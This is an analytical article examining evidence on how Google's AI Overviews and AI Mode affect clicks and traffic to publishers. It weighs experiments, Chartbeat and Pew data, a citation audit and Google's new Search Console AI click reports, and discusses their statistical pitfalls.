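The result is sensitive to each input. With a CTR of 0.7%, the share would be about 18%, and with 1.1%, about 28%. *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces an earlier post in which Shepard put AI answers at 8% of impressions rather than 10%. That change alone would lower the estimate to 18%.

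Zyppy's site is also small. Shepard's figures imply 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, or roughly 560 to 1,120 in four weeks. Chance can easily move a total of that size by 50 clicks, and the estimated loss was only about 125 to 250. Other things changed too. Shepard mentioned that a couple of new posts and searches for the brand had raised the site's average position.

Shepard also reported a "halo effect". Ordinary results seemed to get about 2.3% more clicks while the site also appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. For this site, that amounts to some 10 to 20 clicks over four weeks, and chance alone could produce a much larger difference. Search Console also did not separate clicks on AI links from clicks on ordinary results, so a missing click on one would look just like a missing click on the other.

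Even if exact, Shepard's 21% measures only what a site loses by leaving AI answers while other sites stay. According to Schwartz, overviews still appeared during the test, and only Zyppy's links vanished. The test therefore doesn't show that AI answers increased Zyppy's traffic by 21%. The site could get a fifth of its clicks from AI answers and still have had more visitors before they existed. Zyppy had also worked to win AI citations, so its share is probably higher than most sites'.

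Larger sites could run this test better. The opt-out applies to a Search Console property, which can be a single directory, so a newspaper could opt out a random half of its sections, then swap the halves a month later. Few seem willing to try. Google opened the control to all websites worldwide on 31 August, and a week later it was still citing more than 99.5% of the nearly 15,000 sites Liu checked that block AI crawlers. By mid-November, Liu had found no sign that large numbers of sites had left since then, and Zyppy was the only site whose owner had publicly said it used the control.

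### Links inside the answers

No published experiment seems to have varied the number, position or design of links inside Google's AI answers. Agarwal said the effect of the link changes Google announced in May was "not yet known". He also stressed that his study tested the design in use at the time, not AI search in general, so a different design might take fewer visits from publishers.

When the extension removed an overview, people lost the answer and its links, and the ordinary results moved up the page. Moving a link within an overview does none of these things, so the 40% figure can't be used to predict the effect of better links.

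*Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports on related experiments by SearchPilot, which changed websites rather than Google's page. Most of the changes that moved a site's AI impressions had no clear effect on its unpaid search traffic. This is a reason not to judge the October changes by impressions, but it reveals little about design, because a site might appear more often in a spot that people ignore.

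Agarwal and Sen's data give a rough idea of how many more clicks the links inside overviews would need to make up for those lost to overviews. In an article for ProMarket, they wrote that these links accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If Agarwal and Sen meant clicks on pages with an overview, the links got about 0.03 clicks per search, while hiding the overview added 0.25, so the links would need more than nine times as many. If they meant clicks on all searches, the links got about 0.10 clicks for each search with an overview and would need more than three times as many.

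Google's redesigns are unlikely to achieve either. On these figures, a design that got 20% more people to click the links would recover between 2% and 8% of the lost clicks. That could still help a site that Google cites often. There are also more links now than during the experiment, so the starting point may be higher.

Agarwal thinks changes to the overview would do more, such as showing only a line or two, moving it down the page or letting people choose whether to open it. He doubts Google would do any of this without regulation. In August 2026, Google did the opposite by opening some overviews at full length.

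### A test that would settle the October question

Google could find out whether the October changes work by keeping a random group of users on the old layout while everyone else gets the new one. It has very likely run a test like this already, though it has published no results. The main measure should be clicks to outside websites per search.

For that measure, Google would have to count clicks from the whole page, because a new inline link might take clicks from the ordinary results below it. It would also have to leave out clicks to its own pages, such as Search profiles. And it should divide by searches rather than impressions, because impressions rise whenever Google adds links.

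Assigning people to the old or new layout would be better than assigning individual searches, because someone who gets used to useful links may start looking for them. Both groups would need answers from the same AI model, or the effect of a change in the text could be mistaken for an effect of the links. The test should run long enough for people to stop clicking on thumbnails just because they are new. A third group with no AI answers would show how many of the clicks originally lost to AI answers the new layout recovers.

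*The Washington Post* has shown that a publisher can run a test on this scale. Before launching AI answers in its site search, it assigned readers by browser cookie to see ordinary results alone or with an AI answer above them. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes 37,561 of those readers. The share who got AI answers varied from day to day, so the researchers had to account for when each reader joined. Otherwise, a big news day could have looked like an effect of the AI answers. The *Post* did not vary the links either, but the same method would work for testing them.

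Outside researchers could try a smaller version with a browser extension that hides the thumbnails or inline links for half its users, but they would have trouble getting enough users, whereas Google has billions. If 20% more people clicked the links in overviews, total clicks on those pages would rise by only about 2% to 6%. Judging by how much clicking varied between people in Agarwal and Sen's study, which had about a thousand users, a test would need somewhere between 30,000 and 350,000 to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

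## What traffic measurements show about publishers' losses

The two experiments each followed about a thousand volunteers, while analytics companies record visits to thousands of websites. The 40% fall that reporters quoted in October came from one of these companies. Such records can show how many visits publishers lost, but they are less useful for working out why.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

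Visits from Google Search to sites in Chartbeat's network fell 40.2% between July 2025 and July 2026, after falling 21.9% the year before. Al Bayan gives the fullest account of these figures. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) had reported the 40.2% fall on 24 September, three weeks before Google announced the new links.

A web search did not find the Chartbeat report that contains the 40.2% figure, and Al Bayan does not give the countries or the number of sites behind it. An earlier Chartbeat report, *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), drew on more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, according to Chartbeat's download page. The 40.2% figure probably comes from much the same network.

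That network consists of Chartbeat's clients, as Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) explains. They include sites about health, gardening and shopping, so the network is not a random sample of the world's news sites. AFP's statement that news publishers' traffic from Google fell 40% was also slightly too broad. Visits from Google Discover fell 34.3%, so total traffic from Google fell by between 34.3% and 40%.

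The baseline matters more than either of these points. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, so the 40.2% fall compares two years that both had AI answers. The two annual falls together come to about 53% since July 2024, but even that period starts two months after the launch.

For the average site in the network, Google Search supplied about 9% of pageviews in July 2024 and 5% in July 2026. The site therefore lost roughly 3% of its pageviews directly from the 40% fall. The full loss is larger because Chartbeat counts only the first page a visitor opens as coming from search. It counts any further articles as internal traffic, and the site loses those pageviews too when the visitor never arrives.

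Small sites, with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day, lost 60% of their search traffic, compared with 22% for sites with more than 100,000. Al Bayan describes these as losses over two years, but Chartbeat labels them year-over-year in its chart, so it is unclear whether they took one year or two.

Several similar figures are circulating. Chartbeat gave the Reuters Institute data on more than 2,500 news sites, and the institute also asked 280 media leaders what they expected to happen next. *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, reports both results. Digiday covered a survey of 19 companies by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, and CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) quoted an estimate from the web analytics company Similarweb.

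| Change | Period | Coverage | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% (median) | May–June 2025, against a year earlier | Google Search visits to 19 companies | Reported by publishers |
| −15% | Year to July 2025 | Search traffic worldwide | Similarweb estimate |
| −33% | November 2024 to November 2025 | Google Search visits to 2,500+ news sites | Measured by Chartbeat |
| −34% | December 2024 to December 2025 | Google Search pageviews, Chartbeat's network | Measured by Chartbeat |
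| −40.2% | July 2025 to July 2026 | Google Search visits, Chartbeat's network | Measured by Chartbeat |
| −43% | Three years from the survey | Search engine referrals | Forecast by media leaders |

The three Chartbeat measurements come from overlapping sets of sites, so they are not independent. Digital Content Next found a much smaller loss than the 21.9% Chartbeat measured at about the same time. This may be because its members are mostly large publishers, since Chartbeat's large clients also lost less than its small ones.

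### The latest regional figures

Chartbeat published its newest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, on 15 October, the day Google announced the link changes. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) compares them with figures for the same quarter of 2025. Search's share of pageviews fell from 21% to 12% in North America, from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe and from 53% to 33% in Central Asia. It rose in only one of ten regions, Africa, from 41% to 46%.

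Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer visits from search. If a site's other traffic doubles, search's share falls even if just as many people arrive from Google. Chartbeat says total traffic in its network has been steady, so visits from search probably did fall in most regions. In the United States, total traffic may have fallen too. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, chart a drop at top news sites from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, though the drop looks larger because the comparison starts in the month of a presidential election.

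The regional shares also seem to use a wider definition of search. Google Search supplied 5% of pageviews across the network in July, yet no region has a search share below 12%. Chartbeat may average its sites differently in the two reports, but more likely the regional shares include traffic from Google Discover. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* noted in 2025 that Chartbeat's "search" category included Discover. With Discover included, search brought 565 American and British news publishers 19% of their traffic in July 2025, almost the same share as in early 2019.

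Google's traffic to news publishers appeared stable even as much of it shifted from search to Discover. *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) reports NewzDash data showing that ordinary search supplied 51% of this traffic in 2023 and 27% two years later, while Discover's share rose from 37% to 67.5%. Growth in Discover could offset losses in search until Discover traffic began to fall too.

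North America's quarterly shares since the start of 2025 were 21%, 20%, 21%, 16%, 13%, 13% and 12%. Most of the fall came in two quarters, between the summer of 2025 and early 2026. Year-on-year comparisons continue to show a large drop for a year after such a fall, even if the share has barely changed since. Southern correctly reported in a September headline that the annual decline had steepened, but North America's share had almost stopped falling by then. A share still near 12% at the end of 2026 would therefore not be evidence that Google's new links stopped the decline.

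### What Pew measured in March 2025

The Pew Research Center, a US research organization, studied what people did on individual results pages. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who let an app record their activity throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches. Pew could not see the original results pages, so it repeated every search between 7 and 17 April and checked for an AI summary, which appeared for 18% of the searches.

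Pew found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. All three rates depend on these repeated searches. People also ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with a summary, compared with 16% of visits without one.

Thubron wrote in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that the study proved that AI Overviews take clicks away, contrary to Google's claims. The comparison cannot prove this, for the same reasons that led others to run experiments. The headline figure also leaves out clicks on links inside the summary. Counting those, people clicked a link on 9% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, a 40% difference that happens to match the experiments.

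Pew's percentages are probably too low, however. Pew recorded a click only if the next page someone visited was among the links it collected in April. If someone clicked a news story in March and the story had left the first page of results by April, Pew would have counted that as a visit to a different site. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of searches led to a click when overviews were hidden, far more than Pew's 15%. The difference in click rates between pages with and without summaries is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

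Pew's 1% figure has errors in both directions. Pew collected at most three sources from each summary, so it missed clicks on any others. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it as a click in the summary. The figure also predates most of Google's link updates.

According to Küstür (2026) on the Turkish site Teknoblog, Google objected that Pew's data do not reflect the whole search experience. Google said that people who use AI Overviews type longer and more complex queries, and that the overviews increase the number of searches and put more links on the page.

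The first point is a fair criticism of the comparison. Pew itself found summaries on 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two, so the pages with and without summaries answered different kinds of query. The second point could be true and still not make up for the loss. At 9 clicks per 100 visits instead of 15, people would have to make two-thirds more of these searches to keep the number of clicks the same.

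### An audit of what AI Overviews cite

A newer study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), examined Google's pages without observing any users. It took trending American searches in 19 subject categories from Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. A program entered them into Google from a data center in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that past searches could not affect the results.

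An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches, or 16% if repeated queries count once. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other searches. Agarwal and Sen's volunteers had seen overviews on about four in ten searches only weeks earlier. The choice of queries probably explains most of the difference. Half of the trending searches were about sports, and many were presumably just the names of teams or players.

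The low rate may still be relevant to news publishers because they write about trending topics. Only 7.5% of the political searches produced an overview. If news sites depend heavily on searches like these, AI Overviews had fewer chances to reduce their traffic than the overall rate among ordinary users would suggest.

The overviews cited a median of eight sources. Xu and colleagues compared these sources with the ordinary results on the same page to infer Google's preferences. On average, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page. Social and video platforms made up 14% of the citations but half of the first-page links. The cited sites scored higher for credibility than the first page as a whole, but not higher than its top three results.

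A site can lose clicks to an AI overview that does not cite it, while a cited site can gain visits it would not have had from the ordinary results. Better links help only the cited site. The gains are also uneven, since the 100 most-cited sites received 57% of the citations and more than half of all cited sites appeared only once in 40 days.

Xu and colleagues state that they did not measure lost traffic, although their study's title includes the phrase "publisher impact". Their program compared each cited page with a list that ad blockers use, and found display ads on 50.6% of the pages. This figure is a minimum because the program treated social platforms as having no ads.

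The audit takes its evidence on lost clicks from the first version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment and a study by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. The second study estimated that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. It did not use random assignment, so the estimate depends on a statistical model of what traffic would otherwise have been. The audit does not model lost visits or revenue. Multiplying its share of pages with ads by another study's share of lost clicks would not give a reliable estimate of either, since pages differ greatly in how many visitors they get and how much an ad earns.

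### Other reasons for visits to fall

AI Overviews were already common in July 2025, so they can explain the next year's 40% fall only if Google showed them more often or each one reduced clicks by more. Pew found them on 18% of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen found them on about 40% in early 2026. If that increase was real and each overview cut clicks by 40%, total clicks would have fallen by about 10%. By this rough calculation, most of the fall would have come from AI Mode and causes outside Google's AI features. The true effect of overviews could be larger, because the two samples differ and overviews may have spread faster on news searches.

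One such cause is that some people now ask a chatbot instead of Google. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes research finding that people who adopt chatbots make fewer web searches. Google can't recover the lost visits with better links, because these people never see its page. Visits from chatbots make up less than 1% of pageviews in Chartbeat's network.

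Chatbots can also change which searches remain on Google. If people take their long questions to chatbots and keep using Google to find particular websites, clicks per search could rise while total visits fall. If Google's AI features attract questions people would not otherwise have typed, clicks per search could fall while total visits rise.

The news cycle is a weaker explanation for the fall in search traffic. Weekly pageviews in Chartbeat's network averaged 7.64 billion in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, a 6% fall that Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. But a quiet year would reduce traffic from every source, and traffic from Google Search fell 34% from December to December.

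Google's ranking updates could have contributed more. Half of the first-page links in the audit went to social and video platforms, so a change that favored those platforms would take visits from news sites even on pages without an AI answer. The decline in traffic from Discover also suggests a cause besides AI answers in search, because people scroll through that feed without typing a query. But Google has put AI summaries in Discover too, and they may have contributed to that decline.

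Changes in readers' habits may explain some of publishers' losses. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that visits from people who go straight to a publisher or search for it by name have been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. Among Chartbeat's clients, however, direct traffic grew while traffic from Google fell. The share of visits with no recorded origin also rose, from 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If some of those visits came from Google, Chartbeat's figures overstate the loss of Google traffic, although its report gives no sign of this.

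The choice of starting date can also change the explanation. SparkToro, an audience research firm, found that visits to the top million websites fell 12.2% between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026, while the number of web users grew 24%. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years. In *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, Rijo (2026) asks whether apps, AI answers, unusually high pandemic traffic or a revised user count could be responsible.

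### Why these figures can't judge the new links

A web search found no data on search visits to news sites that covers the periods both before and after Google's announcement on 15 October. The latest figures from Chartbeat and SparkToro stop at the end of September. Chartbeat reports by quarter, so its next figures will probably combine two weeks before the announcement with eleven weeks after it. The redesigned article links reached AI Mode only in late November, more than halfway through that quarter.

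Weekly data would help match changes in traffic to dates, but it would not separate the effect of the links from that of other events in the autumn. Google also updated its rankings in November, and the United States midterm elections early that month would normally have brought news sites more visitors. A publisher whose search visits rose in November could not tell whether the election or the links caused the rise. If visits fell, the links might still have prevented a larger fall.

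The likely effect is also too small to show up in the regional figures. Even if 20% more people clicked the links in overviews, the resulting 2% to 6% gain in clicks would apply only to results pages with an overview. Those pages supplied roughly 30% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's study, so the gain across all searches would be between 0.6% and 1.8%. In North America, that would raise search's share of pageviews from 12% to at most 12.2%, and Chartbeat reports that share in whole percentages.

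## What Google's click data has shown since December 2026

The effect of a change in link design is too small to see in Chartbeat's totals. Since 1 December 2026, Google's AI performance report has given site owners a much more direct measure by showing how many people clicked through to their sites from AI answers. Within a week, SEO specialists and publishers had compared the new figures with those for ordinary search and reached different conclusions.

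### From impressions to clicks

Google launched its generative AI performance report in Search Console in June 2026 with impressions only, so site owners could see how often Google had shown a link but not whether anybody had clicked it. They could break impressions down by page, country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* that only some site owners had access until 31 August, when Google began opening the report to everyone.

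Schwartz asked for click data in October. On 2 November, Google still had nothing to announce, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). Four weeks later, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026) announced data on clicks and click-through rate (CTR) for sites worldwide. Google also added both metrics to its separate report on AI features in Discover.

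The announcement also covered query groups and impression share. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, described both as still to come, so many site owners probably got the click data first.

Query groups sort searches into topics because Google won't show site owners the individual searches that led to an AI answer. Schwartz quotes Google's explanation that so many of these searches are "one-of-a-kind" that it could not show them without breaking its privacy rules. This is believable, since a long question about someone's illness or divorce might identify them. But without the individual searches, a site can't check whether the same search brought more clicks after Google moved a link.

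Impression share seems to show how often a site appears in AI answers on a topic. *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026) states that Google reports it in bands of 20 percentage points. A site's share could rise from 22% to 38% and stay in the same band.

### What counts as a click or an impression

Google defines a click as a user clicking through from an AI feature to the site, so a click that only opens a publisher's Search profile on Google should not count.

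The way Google counts impressions matters for the October changes. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page from before the December release, explains that the main chart counts impressions by property, which is usually a whole site. Two links to the same site in one AI answer therefore count as one impression. The table of pages counts each page separately, so links to two different articles give each article an impression. As a result, the chart and the table can show different totals for the same period.

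Site owners can't separate AI Overviews data from AI Mode data. The help page lists no setting for it, and Google did not announce one in December. A site with a combined AI click-through rate of 1% could be getting 2% in one feature and 0.5% in the other.

A further problem for news sites is that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the report counts clicks on headlines in the Top Stories box that sometimes appears in an AI Overview. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, calls this the biggest gap in the report. A headline in a news box probably attracts more clicks than a small citation, so a newspaper's good AI CTR might come from a format that Google had used for years on ordinary results pages.

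Sanchez says a site's total in the main Search report already includes clicks from AI answers, so adding the two figures would count the AI clicks twice. For Discover, Wilson-Beales found nothing in Google's help pages on whether the main totals include the AI figures, and advises against adding the AI figures to those totals or subtracting them.

The click data goes back about three months. On 6 December, Sanchez could compare figures from 5 September to 4 December. Wilson-Beales was able to compare two periods as early as the day of the release, so Google must have included past clicks rather than starting the count on 1 December.

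He also points out that the AI figures are missing from the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data. Anyone studying many sites has to export each report by hand, which may be why most of the first checks covered ten sites or fewer.

### Billions of clicks a week

When Google released the data, it claimed that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". It had made the same claim in July, when Search Engine Journal noted that Google gave no exact number and that nobody could work out what share of all its clicks came from AI features.

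Google's claim that AI features send billions of clicks a week is too vague to show what share of Search clicks they account for. Google also says that Search as a whole sends billions of clicks a day. If "billions" can mean anything from two to nine billion, AI features send between 2 and 9 billion clicks a week, and Search sends between 14 and 63 billion. The AI share could then be anywhere from 3% to 64%. That range includes Agarwal and Sen's estimate that links in AI Overviews get about 8% of clicks, but it is too wide to favor their estimate over most others.

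Billions of clicks is also less impressive when compared with the number of users. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, so two billion clicks a week would average less than one per user a week.

The claim is probably true, but publishers were not disputing it. They say they get fewer visits than they would without AI answers, and a total can't show whether they are right without an earlier figure for comparison. Search Engine Roundtable made a similar point in July, noting that Google was not claiming to send more clicks than before.

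Google also said, as quoted by Sanchez, that nearly a third of the clicks from its AI features go to sites the person had not visited from Search in the past year. New readers are valuable to a publisher that wants subscribers, but the quote includes no comparable figure for ordinary results, where the share could also be about a third. Someone who reads a newspaper daily in its app would also count as a new visitor if they had not reached its website through Google in the past year.

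### What the 50% claim means

Google also claimed that 50% of the sites that get impressions in AI features every day have a higher CTR there than in Search overall.

Google's claim that half of sites have a higher CTR in AI features also means that the other half have the same CTR or a lower one, so the typical site sees little difference. The claim also leaves out sites that appear in AI answers only occasionally.

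More importantly, Google's claim is about the share of sites, and each site counts once, whatever its size. In an invented example, a small site has 1,000 impressions in AI answers and 30 clicks, a CTR of 3%, against 2% in Search overall. A large site has 1,000,000 impressions in AI answers and 1,000 clicks, a CTR of 0.1%, against 1% overall. Half of these sites have a higher CTR in AI answers than in Search overall, as Google says of the web. But together they have 1,030 clicks on 1,001,000 impressions in AI answers, a combined CTR of about 0.1%.

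Schwartz's figures show the same effect with real sites. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, wrote that he had looked at more than ten sites, though his breakdown is of ten. They had 165 million impressions in AI features and about 250,000 clicks. One site had 92.8% of the impressions but only 68.5% of the clicks, which is enough to work out its CTR and that of the others combined:

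| | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153 million | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| Other nine sites | 12 million | 79,000 | 0.66% |
| All ten sites | 165 million | 250,000 | 0.15% |

So the pooled figure of 0.15% mostly reflects one very large site. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%, with five below 1% and three above 3.5%. If every site counts equally, the average is at least 1.5%, or at least ten times the pooled figure.

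The pooled CTR better measures how often people click when Google shows a link to one of these sites. The average of the sites' individual CTRs is a better indication of what an owner might find in Search Console, but with ten sites and a range this wide, it is a poor predictor of any particular site's CTR.

A CTR of 0.15% is the rate for one site at a time, so it understates how often people click on any link in an AI answer. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite a median of eight sources. If each of eight sites got a click 0.15% of the time, the whole overview would get one about 1.2% of the time, close to the 1% that Pew measured in 2025. This comparison is very rough, because Schwartz's figures include AI Mode and Google doesn't show every cited source equally prominently.

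Schwartz's pooled figure does not refute Google's 50% claim, because testing that claim would also require each site's overall CTR in Search. He gives both rates for Search Engine Roundtable, where the CTR was 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall. Shepard had estimated similar rates for his own SEO site (0.9% and 0.4%) before Google released any click data. Schwartz wrote that many similar sites also had a higher CTR in AI features, while some others had a much lower one.

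### Other early checks

Several people compared the two rates in the first week. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) combined the figures for ten sites on the day of the release. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, looked at a group of sites that included several publishers. Sanchez compared the rates for clients of his agency, BlakSheep Creative, which sells SEO and web design to small businesses. Schwartz also ran polls on X and LinkedIn.

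| Check | Sample | AI CTR compared with search overall |
|---|---|---|
| Southern | Ten sites, combined | Less than half |
| Wilson-Beales | Sites he had access to | Lower on most |
| Schwartz, polls | SEO specialists who chose to answer | Lower for somewhat more of them |
| Schwartz, own site | One site about SEO | Higher (0.7% against 0.4%) |
| Sanchez | Five local businesses | Higher on all five |

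Some of these results can be true together. Southern combined the data from his ten sites, so one or two large sites could have determined the result, as happened in Schwartz's sample. Even if half of Southern's sites had a higher CTR in AI answers, the combined rate could still have been less than half.

Wilson-Beales challenges Google's claim more directly because he compared individual sites, but he wrote that his sites weren't a fair sample of the web and that he was not calling Google wrong. Google's claim covers every kind of site, and publishers may belong to the half that does worse. He advised publishers to check their own figures before repeating Google's claim in a board meeting.

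The polls are weaker evidence. People who had just found a surprising number may have been more likely to respond, and every reply counted equally, whether from someone with a blog or someone with a hundred clients. The polls were also still open when Schwartz described them.

Sanchez's clients show why the type of business matters. They were a vehicle title and registration service, a trash can cleaning company, a bail bonds company, a commercial cleaning company and a portable storage company. An AI answer can explain how bail works, but the reader still needs somebody to post it. A newspaper lacks this protection because it sells information.

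The title service had 1,710 clicks on 60,500 impressions in three months, a click-through rate of 2.8%, compared with 1.45% in Search overall. About half of all its clicks from Google came through AI answers, compared with Shepard's estimate of 21% for his site. Wilson-Beales found that AI features brought his typical site only "a noticeable minority" of its clicks.

The agency's figures warrant caution. It compared only the five businesses with enough AI traffic, which probably favors sites that do well in AI answers. According to the article's summary, AI CTR was higher on "most" client sites, so it may have been lower on others. The agency also offers a free "AI Click Check" to readers who might become clients, and good news about AI clicks helps it sell its services.

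Part of the advantage comes from weak ordinary results. The storage company had the lowest AI CTR of the five, at 1.2%, but also the largest gap, with an AI CTR almost five times its overall CTR, because its overall CTR was only 0.25%. A site that ranks far down the page for many searches collects impressions that hardly anyone clicks, which lowers its overall CTR and makes its AI CTR look high by comparison.

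Counting by property can also distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose a site appears in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results on 100 searches, and gets one click in total from each. Its AI CTR is 1%. If the main Search report counts each search as one impression for the site, its overall CTR is 2%, from two clicks on 100 impressions. The AI link then looks half as good as search overall, even though it did as well as the ordinary link. Google's 50% claim may therefore slightly understate how well links in its AI features perform compared with ordinary links.

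These samples should not be added together, because Schwartz's ten sites and Southern's ten may overlap. Wilson-Beales's and Sanchez's samples probably don't, since one covered several publishers and the other small local businesses. Marie Haynes, an SEO consultant, used only her own data. *Google's Generative AI Click Reports In GSC* (Haynes, 2026) presents her analysis as a guide to what site owners can do with the report, so it doesn't help much in judging Google's claim about the whole web.

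### Comparing the same pages

A later result suggests that the sites' overall rates were partly misleading. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, reported on 7 December that AI links had a lower CTR than regular links across whole sites, but a higher CTR on the same pages for every page type except homepages.

This sounds impossible, but it can happen when AI answers link to a different mix of pages. The figures below are invented:

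| | Ordinary results | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 300 clicks on 1,000 impressions (30%) | 10 clicks on 100 impressions (10%) |
| Articles | 90 clicks on 9,000 impressions (1%) | 30 clicks on 2,000 impressions (1.5%) |
| Whole site | 390 clicks on 10,000 impressions (3.9%) | 40 clicks on 2,100 impressions (1.9%) |

People who search for a newspaper by name nearly always want its homepage, and many of them click, which raises the overall CTR of ordinary results. AI answers link mostly to articles, which have a low CTR in both AI answers and ordinary results. In the example, AI links have a higher CTR than ordinary results for articles, which are most of what the site publishes, but only half the CTR across the whole site.

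The comparison by page is fairer to Google, but it doesn't measure how AI answers affect traffic. An article's ordinary link might have a 1% CTR because an AI Overview sits above it. Even if the article's link in the overview has a CTR of 1.5%, the article could get fewer clicks than it would have from a results page with no overview.

The largest early sample comes from Siege Media, a content marketing agency that also sells services for visibility in AI answers. Mankle (2026), in *Google AI CTR Benchmarks [143-Site Study]*, analyzed 143 sites by industry and type of page. The study came out four days before Southern's article on page types, which may well be based on it, in which case the two are a single piece of evidence.

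Wilson-Beales also compared new and old articles on two sites. On both, recent stories had a higher CTR in AI features than older ones. But they also did better in Search overall, so he concluded that the pattern may have more to do with news than with AI.

### How more links can lower CTR

CTR is a poor way to judge a change that adds links, because it can fall while visits rise. For example, if Google links to a site in more answers, the site might go from 20 clicks on 1,000 impressions to 30 clicks on 2,000 (invented numbers). Its CTR would then fall from 2% to 1.5%.

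If Google instead adds the new links to answers that already linked to the site, the chart still shows 1,000 impressions because it counts one impression per site. The same 30 clicks would then give a CTR of 3%. If the second link in each answer goes to a different article, the table of pages shows a total of 2,000 impressions and an average CTR of 1.5%.

Google's October announcement of more inline links is consistent with either case, so a site's click-through rate could rise or fall by a lot with the same gain in visits.

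In one dataset from *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), by the agency Seer Interactive, impressions had already more than doubled while clicks stayed flat, so click-through rate (CTR) must have fallen by more than half. Seer attributed this to Google citing the sites for more searches, so the older citations had not necessarily stopped bringing in clicks.

The same thing may have happened on Wilson-Beales's sites. AI impressions rose on all of them between the two periods he compared, and CTR fell on most. He correctly concluded that being seen more often doesn't necessarily bring more readers, but the lower CTR doesn't show that these sites lost readers.

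### Before and after 15 October

The three months of click data include the October announcement. With Sanchez's dates, a site owner has 40 days of data before 15 October and 51 days from that date on. This is the first public data that anyone outside Google could use to look for an effect of the new links on clicks from AI answers.

Even a fairly small site could detect a large change. The title service's 1,710 clicks come to about 19 a day, or roughly 750 in the first period and 960 in the second if nothing changed. Chance could easily make the daily rate differ by up to 10% between the two periods, so a 20% improvement would probably stand out, but a 5% one would not. Even a 20% gain would be harder to see in the company's total traffic from Google.

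Finding a change in clicks is much easier than showing that the new links caused it. One difficulty is that Google had already started adding links by the first period. Google said on 15 October that it had been increasing the number of inline links, and Peec AI saw a jump in overviews with external links in September. If those links brought extra clicks, they raised the first period's numbers, and the comparison will understate the effect of the whole series of changes.

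The second period also mixes days with different link designs. Google began changing the position of inline links on 15 October, but the redesigned "Dive Deeper" section didn't start to reach AI Mode until around 24 November. Its effect could therefore show in only about the last 11 of the 51 days, and only for users who had it.

The second period also included Google's November ranking updates, the midterm elections and the start of the Christmas shopping season. In the same weeks, Google was opening overviews at full length for more searches. This may have shown users links that they previously had to click "Show more" to see. The extra impressions could lower CTR even if people clicked as often as before.

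Google advises site owners to compare a recent period with an earlier one, see which pages keep getting clicks, and check whether a change follows a wider trend or a seasonal pattern, according to *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026).

A publisher could improve on a simple comparison of two periods by using only articles published before September, so that new stories don't change the mix, and leaving out any tied to the election. For each article, it could subtract AI clicks from all Search clicks to get the other Search clicks, then compare how the two changed. If AI clicks rose by 30% and other Search clicks rose by 5%, the season is unlikely to explain the whole increase in AI clicks.

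The publisher would then need to check impressions. If Google showed AI answers on more searches, AI clicks would rise regardless of the new links. The publisher should also check the article's total clicks, since a gain of 30 AI clicks brings no extra readers if the article's ordinary result loses 30.

Doing this for hundreds of sites would average out events that affected only some of them, such as a popular story or a technical fault, but not Google's own updates, which reached many sites at about the same time. Comparing with autumn 2025 would remove much of the seasonal effect, but the click data Sanchez found goes back only to September 2026. Site owners will have to wait until autumn 2027 for a year-on-year comparison, and Google will probably have changed the links again by then.
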